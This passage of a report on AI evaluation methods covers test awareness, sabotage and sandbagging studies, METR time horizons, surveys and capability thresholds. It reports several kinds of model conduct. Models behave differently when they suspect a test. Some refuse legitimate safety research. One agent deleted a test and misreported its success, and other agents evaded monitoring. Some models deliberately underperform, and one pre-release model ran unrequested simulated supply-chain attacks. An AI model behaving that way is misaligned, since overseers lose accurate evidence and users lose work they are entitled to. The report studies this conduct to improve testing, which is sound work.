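Altering the patterns can help answer that question. Anthropic suppressed several of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explained in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, depending on the pattern. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on suspecting a test, although suppressing a pattern may also disrupt the model in other ways.

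### Awareness can push a score either way

Most of the early worry was that models would behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, special training cut covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from about 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found that the models misbehaved less when they were aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from that awareness, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

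In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

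Suppose those two rates for Fable 5.2 held everywhere, and the model recognised 80% of tests and mistook 5% of real jobs for tests. It would then take shortcuts in about 12% of test runs but about 33% of customers' jobs.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' performance on a safety test with their decisions in similar situations in real use. The test checks whether an agent respects warnings encountered during a long task. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). References to being tested appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

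The most likely explanation is that the models misjudged the purpose of the test. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a model has a reason to ignore a warning it thinks is a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. This may also explain peralice's result, since Fable 5.2 could see from the added line what the benchmark measured.

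According to Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*, researchers at Google DeepMind saw something similar in Gemini. The model took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game.

There is therefore no standard correction for test awareness. Testers have to find out how a model interprets the purpose of each test, and a test about warnings should look as little as possible like one about planted instructions. A distorted test can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The pattern is rough because it is based on only six models and Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

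### A case study in simulated research work

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of a propensity test that also measures evaluation awareness. It covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have replaced all four, so the study's method is now more useful than its results.

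AISI tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The test imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as it might run inside Anthropic. AISI used Petri, a tool that automates this kind of role play, to have another model play the user and make up the results of the assistant's commands.

AISI varied the goal of the research, the work involved, whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model, and whether the assistant worked alone. One combination might require the assistant to write training data that would make its own model less inclined to preserve itself. A model that objected could quietly write bad data.

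AISI found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every run in the sample a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work, especially when the goal was to make models less likely to protect themselves or report wrongdoing. Whether the research would affect the assistant itself made little difference overall. The other two models refused much less often.

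Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when AISI staff asked for help with their own research, so the simulation wasn't the only cause of these refusals. The refusals weaken the sabotage result because a model that openly declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. Runs with refusals therefore provide little evidence of what the model would do if it agreed.

To check how realistic the simulation was, AISI took records of its own staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks through the simulated version. It then showed the models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. The models did little better than guessing, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But they could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was unusually sensitive.

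AISI therefore distinguishes between two reasons a model might recognise a test: an unconvincing environment and the task itself. Better simulation can make the first less common. The second may be unavoidable, because companies seldom give models such high-stakes work. If they did, a model might be just as suspicious in real use, and the test would still be representative, provided the real and simulated tasks were alike.

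The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but AISI couldn't read its full reasoning. Petri also let the model playing the user rewind a conversation and try again when the assistant became suspicious. If testers counted only the final version of each conversation, they would be partly selecting for conversations in which the assistant didn't mention a test.

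AISI warns that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. Newer models have made this harder to rule out. Apollo Research found that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested was "so strong" that Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment, according to the Longterm Wiki. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic says this weakens behavioural tests as evidence of alignment, and that it will keep making separate arguments for safety alongside them.

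### Bringing tests closer to real use

Evaluators can avoid artificial scenarios by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the rate for real conversations (5.38%).

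The replays also predicted some changes in behaviour before release. In the 13 cases where a type of prohibited content later became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 times for a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past. They were less good at forecasting the actual rates for GPT-5.4, and on the main statistical measure did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to technical differences between the replays and the live service.

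Replaying an agent's work is harder because every command needs a believable result. OpenAI had a language model simulate the results, giving it access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of past commands. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for real in 49.5% of cases, up from 11.6% when the simulating model lacked those aids, so it was now doing about as well as guessing. OpenAI cautions that a more capable model may notice flaws that this one missed.

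Real conversations rarely include the situations that safety testers worry about most, such as a model with a chance to sabotage research on its successor, so testers still need invented scenarios for these.

As OpenAI acknowledges, outsiders also can't usually get the conversations, because they are private. Public collections are a partial substitute. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used WildChat, a set of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT data.

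The remaining option is to watch models in real use. Their behaviour there has real consequences and is what testers want to predict, though a model may still suspect a test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real programming sessions for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

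Such evidence is available only after someone starts using the model, and a monitor may miss the worst cases. Two models are also hard to compare if their users give them different work. Developers can reduce the delay by monitoring their own staff's use before release and turning each failure into a test. OpenAI did this in 2026 after incidents with a model built for long tasks, and found that improvements on the new tests carried over to real use.

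In a December statement, OpenAI proposed combining fixed tests and monitoring with a third method, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. This kind of search can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure happens, because the agents keep adjusting the situation until something goes wrong.

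### What a misbehaviour rate applies to

In September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack compromises software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of Astra's task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks were entirely simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect hacking, were switched off.

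The 29.2% rate applies to that version of the model, on that task, without those filters. It isn't an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary sessions, where most users ask for nothing like this and the filters are on. It also isn't a worst case, since a different task might produce a higher rate. If Astra treated the task as a possible simulation, it may have attacked more often because nobody would get hurt, or less often because someone was watching.

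Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete the attack under the same conditions. This comparison is more useful than either rate alone, and it gives OpenAI a good reason to look for the cause. But part of the gap could come from a difference in ability, because a model that tries the attack and fails doesn't count as completing it. Testers would need to report attempts as well as completions to separate ability from willingness.

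A security company that planned to run Astra without the filters should find out what changes the 29.2% rate. It could rerun the test with a list of permitted targets in the prompt, then with the filters on, changing one thing at a time. If the list cut the rate to 3%, the company would know that clear instructions help a great deal but aren't enough by themselves.

### Finding hidden abilities

Anthropic's Risk Report says a model might sandbag because a person told it to or by its own choice, for instance to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Real cases are hard to confirm because testers seldom know what the model could have done. Researchers therefore build models in which they have deliberately hidden certain abilities, and see whether testers can recover them.

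In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

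Poor demonstrations recovered less of the ability, however many the researchers used. When they had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for good answers still recovered most of the ability in many cases. Both methods become less reliable when a model is better at the task than anyone who could demonstrate it or judge the result. The models in these experiments were also small by current standards.

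Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested sandbagging detection as a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. It gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. The second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed. Its judgement of a model counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

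| Model | Truth | Second team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The second team judged one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. In the first round, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Tools that read the models' internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

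Training on one correct demonstration revealed that Cedar was holding back. Later analysis showed that the same method would have restored Oak's full performance on the hacking tasks where it was holding back, but the team had run out of time to try it. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work on these models, although in the 2024 experiments training on one group of problems had often restored performance on others. Testers should therefore prepare a demonstration for every kind of task they want to measure.

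Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The reason for the increase hardly matters for a capability test. If one worked example takes the water-company model from 6 flags to 22, the model is over the threshold of 20 whether it had been hiding the ability or had just learned what the task required. The reason matters much more for deciding whether to trust the model, because one that hid its hacking skill may be hiding other things.

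The exercise used ten models, including five in a practice round, and one team of examiners, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. The researchers also trained the sandbagging in directly. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to detect if it wrote those reasons down, or harder if it resisted the training.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on the tested tasks before relying on a low score. Outside evaluators often lack the access to do this. They can still report what the model did, but they shouldn't claim that transcripts and prompts alone have ruled out sandbagging, since a team that had 160 hours and used those methods misjudged four of five models.

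## When models outgrow the tests

A test can also lose its value because a model performs at its full ability and passes. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the upper limit of their ability. If one model captures 38 of the 40 flags in the water-company test and its successor captures 39, nobody can tell from the scores whether the successor is slightly better or ten times better.

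A safety test can usually still rank models well after it has stopped setting an upper limit on what they can do. Many tests can rule out a dangerous ability only because they are easier than the real attack, and that argument no longer works once a model passes. Passing doesn't prove that the model could shut down a real water company, but the developer can no longer use the test to claim that it couldn't. In the water-company example, the developer loses that claim at 20 flags, when half the test is still available for comparing models.

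Faulty questions lower a test's ceiling further. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences within that range may be noise. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating.

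### How METR computes a time horizon

Scores on MMLU can't be compared with scores on its harder successors, because nobody knows how much harder the successors are. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring every task on the same scale, how long a skilled person takes to complete it. The tasks range from questions that take a few seconds to programming projects of many hours.

METR first pays programmers to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

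p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. It would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes, because the curve is shallow and tasks have to be much shorter for success to rise from 50% to 80%.

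The curve uses the logarithm of task length because going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task matters about as much as going from one hour to two. The logarithmic scale also lets METR compare models released years apart. In Lee's figures, GPT-2 has a horizon of about two seconds and GPT-5 has one of about three hours, roughly 5,400 times as long.

### Why the estimate fails near the top

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. If a model solves nearly every task, METR has only a few failures from which to estimate where the curve falls.

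Suppose the longest tasks in a test are five that take people 16 hours each, and β is again 0.6. From those five tasks alone, we would calculate a horizon of about 10 hours for a model that solves two, 26 hours for one that solves three, and 79 hours for one that solves four. A model that solves all five would have no finite horizon. The real calculation is less extreme because it uses every task, but β is also uncertain, and its estimate depends heavily on the failures on long tasks.

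METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, already had this problem. It was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Opus 4.6 appeared to have doubled the record in two months, but with an interval that wide, the jump could have been due to chance.

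Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit that spring. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, so "at least 16 hours" reflects the test's limit as much as the model's ability. The next month, METR declined to endorse any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the treatment of cheating was a further problem.

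Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that Mythos Preview reached the test's limit only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about the measurement, and the 80% figure is also more relevant for anyone deciding whether to trust a model with unsupervised work. That figure is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need an 80% success rate. A rule-out claim about such an attacker depends on the part of the curve that METR could no longer measure.

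### How good the human times are

Even in the middle of the range, a time horizon is only as reliable as the human task times used to calculate it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much those times matter. METR had treated each task's time as exactly known, although some times came from very few attempts and others from a rule of thumb because nobody had finished the task.

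METR had also ignored failed attempts. If one person finishes a task in 6 hours and two others give up after 12, the recorded time is 6 hours, which is surely too low for a typical programmer. Accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A larger error is possible if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than the programmers it wants to compare models with. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37.

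The growth rate was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles and the ratio between any two stays the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole series since GPT-2 also stayed at 196 days, though recent models have improved faster than that.

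ErnestScribbler couldn't test one kind of error that might change the estimated growth rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low compared with those of older models.

A safety threshold set in hours is therefore much less reliable than a forecast of when horizons will double. A developer whose model has a 15-hour horizon can't confidently rule out a danger just because the dangerous task takes 20 hours.

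### METR's November 2026 update

METR replaced its saturated task set with a broader one on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The rest of its title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

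Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Automatically scored tests cover the same kinds of tasks as this training, so they will tend to saturate first and to overstate how good models are at other tasks.

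The judgement tasks are now METR's most informative ones for a rule-out claim, because models still fail them. But a failure depends on what a few METR employees consider useful, and it may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of capability. Human times are also even less reliable for the longer tasks. If nobody has completed a project under observation, its estimated time could be wrong by more than the spread in times among the people METR timed.

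### What harder tests cost

Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). By April the longest tasks took about 30 hours, and METR hadn't expected to need such long tasks so soon.

Lee estimates the cost of extending the measurements to longer tasks. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks or dealing with people who quit partway through. Many good programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Running the model on tasks this long also costs more.

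Paying for longer tasks keeps a test useful for surprisingly little extra time. If models' time horizons double every four months, raising the longest task from 30 hours to 160 adds about ten months. Writing and checking the new tasks could take up much of that time.

Keeping tasks private protects them from contamination, but it doesn't stop models from outgrowing them. A test that specialists spent six months writing was hard for the models that existed when they started, but it may not be hard for newer ones. Specialists also tend to choose problems with definite answers that a computer can grade, and developers train models on many similar problems, even if the test's own problems stay private. No model had completed The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated corporate attack, before April 2026, but by May one had completed it in most of its attempts.

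When a model reaches 85% on a private test, outsiders also can't tell whether the remaining 15% is difficult or impossible. A tester could keep the test useful for longer by writing tasks of several lengths in advance and releasing the harder ones only as models catch up, but that means paying for tasks that every current model will fail.

### Fewer and messier tasks

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose giving models a few long, messy tasks in real settings instead of building a bigger benchmark. They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that testers can specify exactly, grade automatically and run on a low budget. Exact specification and automatic grading overstate the ability of a model that developers have trained on similar problems, while a low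 budget can understate ability by cutting off work the model would have finished.

In an open-world evaluation, people may step in when the model gets stuck on something incidental, and the main result is a detailed analysis of what the model did. Kapoor and colleagues have started CRUX, a project to run these evaluations regularly, and Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance reports that they plan a new experiment every one to two months. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent in the first experiment built a breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store almost unaided, with two errors and at a cost of about $1,000.

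A single run like this is a good early warning because it gives app store operators a reason to prepare for a flood of automated submissions. It can't establish a success rate or support a rule-out claim. Evaluators also need to record the human help carefully, so that readers can judge whether the person removed a trivial obstacle or did the hard part.

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar limitation. METR used five tasks and had access to the model for 10 business days, which leaves little time to try a second scaffold. If a model failed all five tasks in such a test, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 45%, even with perfect elicitation. If it passed all five, the testers would have no upper limit. A test this small is mainly useful for seeing how the model worked and where it went wrong.

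Another substitute is a measure with no top score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a one-percent speedup costs roughly $2,500 in human work.

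Six models tried to improve on a record that was already highly tuned, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. A better model can always find a larger speedup, or find the same one for less money, so the measure should stay useful for longer than a pass mark would. But it covers only one contest, and its figure for the cost of human work comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate of the effort.

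### Measuring real work

Developers can also count how often models succeed at the work their own staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on research tasks inside the company:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of very roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is far below the 16 hours or more that Mythos Preview had reached on METR's tasks months earlier. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

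In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart and forecasts based on it badly overstate what models can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Witkin had made a related complaint about the tasks in *Against the METR graph*. METR itself acknowledges that a computer can score all of the tasks, that none involves working with other agents, and that few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin even doubts that we can learn anything of substance from the chart.

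That seems too strong. Horizons on the real tasks are much lower, but they also rose quickly, more than doubling in seven months on the rough calculation above. The direction of METR's trend therefore isn't an artefact of tidy tasks, though its level may well be. The lower real-world figures still need as much caution as the higher ones when they are used to support a rule-out claim. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its staff don't try as hard as an evaluator would to get the best out of an agent on every job. The mix of jobs they hand over also probably changes as the models improve.

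### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of the tests of how well models work on their own, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could fully automate research and development, including AI research. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that it couldn't, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low.

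The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five people chose a higher one. Anthropic contacted those five and found that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

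METR reviewed the argument with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, May 2026).

The answer options were the most obvious defect. If all 16 employees had put the chance that the model could replace a junior colleague at 40%, they would all have ticked the lowest box. The survey would then have looked unanimous, even though a 40% chance is far from "very low".

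METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. Its trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that employees who hadn't spent much time with a model could guess how much better that model would do with the best scaffold.

The survey's wording favoured a reassuring answer. Anthropic stated in the title and opening line that it would use the survey to rule ASL-4, a stricter level of protection, in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated these problems as minor, along with the small sample and the follow-ups. It saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had only summaries to judge from.

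Even if every conversation was fair, the follow-ups had another weakness, because Anthropic checked for misunderstandings only among people whose answers pointed to danger. Someone who misread the question and ticked the lowest box never got a message. Correcting errors in only one direction shifts the result in that direction, even if each correction is honest.

One of the five also never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no. The accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one gave no direct answer. METR published a second version of its review that assumed Anthropic would correct the error.

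METR's larger objection was to the argument itself, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress might accelerate enough to create the same dangers, and a survey about replacing a junior employee could miss that acceleration. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

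METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own test results, and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible account of it automating a risky field. Anthropic didn't have that record of public use at the time of release. METR's results came from a test that was itself close to saturation, although even the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is less than the months of connected work that a junior researcher does.

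METR's proposed changes to the survey would be easy to make. Anthropic could add an option such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage. It could also survey more employees, describe how long each had used the model, and word the questions neutrally. METR also recommends tracking measures that might reveal acceleration early, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on research. The survey changes would make the results more informative, but 50 employees of one company who use the same tools and read the same internal messages may still make the same mistake.

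### Looking inside the company

METR tried a more thorough substitute that autumn. From 12 August to 29 October it worked with internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees had claimed to work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and time saved by one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

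This approach measures the feared outcome directly, so it doesn't need a test that models can outgrow, but it relies on the company to disclose the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index behind the estimate also uses tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement for the same reason METR's older tests did.

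## Thresholds and what a result can rule out

AI companies write most of their capability thresholds in words. A typical threshold describes a model that significantly helps a novice make a biological weapon. No test gives its result in those terms, so someone has to decide which score counts as significant help.

### From words to a score

A developer testing for that threshold first has to decide who counts as a novice, since a biology undergraduate needs much less help than someone who has never held a pipette. The developer then has to choose what to compare the model with, how much improvement is "significant", and which task to use as a substitute for building a prohibited weapon. Two developers could make different but reasonable choices, test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

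Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gives the thresholds for the small weapon-planning trial described earlier. Anthropic's threat modelling suggested that the model would add significant risk if it multiplied people's scores by 5 or more, and that the risk would stay acceptable at 2.8 or less. The measured ratio was 2.53.

Judged by that number alone, Opus 4 did not need stricter protection. Anthropic still released it under ASL-3, a stricter level, because the evidence as a whole no longer let the company rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was reasonable, because with groups that small, the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

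Any figure like 2.8 also depends on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how many would fail without help. Nobody can check those guesses against experience, because so few of these attacks have happened. Publishing a number is still worthwhile because it gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

### How three companies word their levels

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic calls its levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind calls its levels Critical Capability Levels. The table compares their wording for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's wording comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

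| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making known weapons, with significant help from the model |
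| Anthropic CB-2 | Skilled teams | Making novel weapons, with significant help from the model |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe nearly the same danger. One difference is that OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline doesn't rise with each new release. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which is harder to test because it also depends on how many attackers there are and how many of them can use the model. In principle, a model could cross that level because more people gained access to it, even if its abilities stayed the same.

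Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company.

Companies also revise the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. A revision may fix a problem, but "not reached" in August can then refer to a different threshold than it did in February.

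### Reached, not ruled out, or treated as reached

When a company says that a model has reached a level, it claims to have evidence that the condition for that level is met. Anthropic made this claim about its threshold for AI-accelerated research in a November 2026 document for investors.

"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has crossed the threshold." In May 2025, Anthropic said it had not established that Claude Opus 4 was over the relevant threshold, but it could no longer show that the model was below it, as it had done for every earlier model.

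A company can apply the protections for a capability level as a precaution, without determining whether the model has reached that level. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs by itself, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

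A company that can't rule out a capability level often adds protections as a precaution, as happened with Opus 4, but it can also admit the doubt and keep only its ordinary protections. Readers therefore need to check both what the company believes about the model's ability and which protections it has switched on.

Acting as a precaution is usually safer, but it can weaken the incentive to keep testing. A developer that has already added safeguards gains little from learning whether they were necessary. The safety case also then depends on the safeguards rather than the model's limits, and safeguards can fail unnoticed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company then raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

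### Early-warning levels

An early-warning level is a score set below the danger point to give the developer time to prepare. The gap between the two has to cover how much models could improve before the next test, how much they could improve while the developer builds its protections, and any measurement error.

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a 32-hour time horizon on hacking tasks would be too dangerous to release with ordinary protections. Suppose also that horizons double every four months, the developer tests every four months, and new protections take two months to build. If a model scores just below the warning level, six months of growth could pass before the protections are ready, which would multiply the horizon by about 2.8. The warning level therefore has to be about 11 hours.

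With monthly tests, the longest delay would be three months, and the developer could raise the warning level to about 19 hours. But if horizons began to double every two months, a developer that still tested every four months would need a warning level of only 4 hours. Developers therefore have to test more often or act earlier when models improve faster.

None of these figures allows for measurement error, which can be larger than the gap. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a model measured at 10 hours might already be past the danger point of 32 hours.

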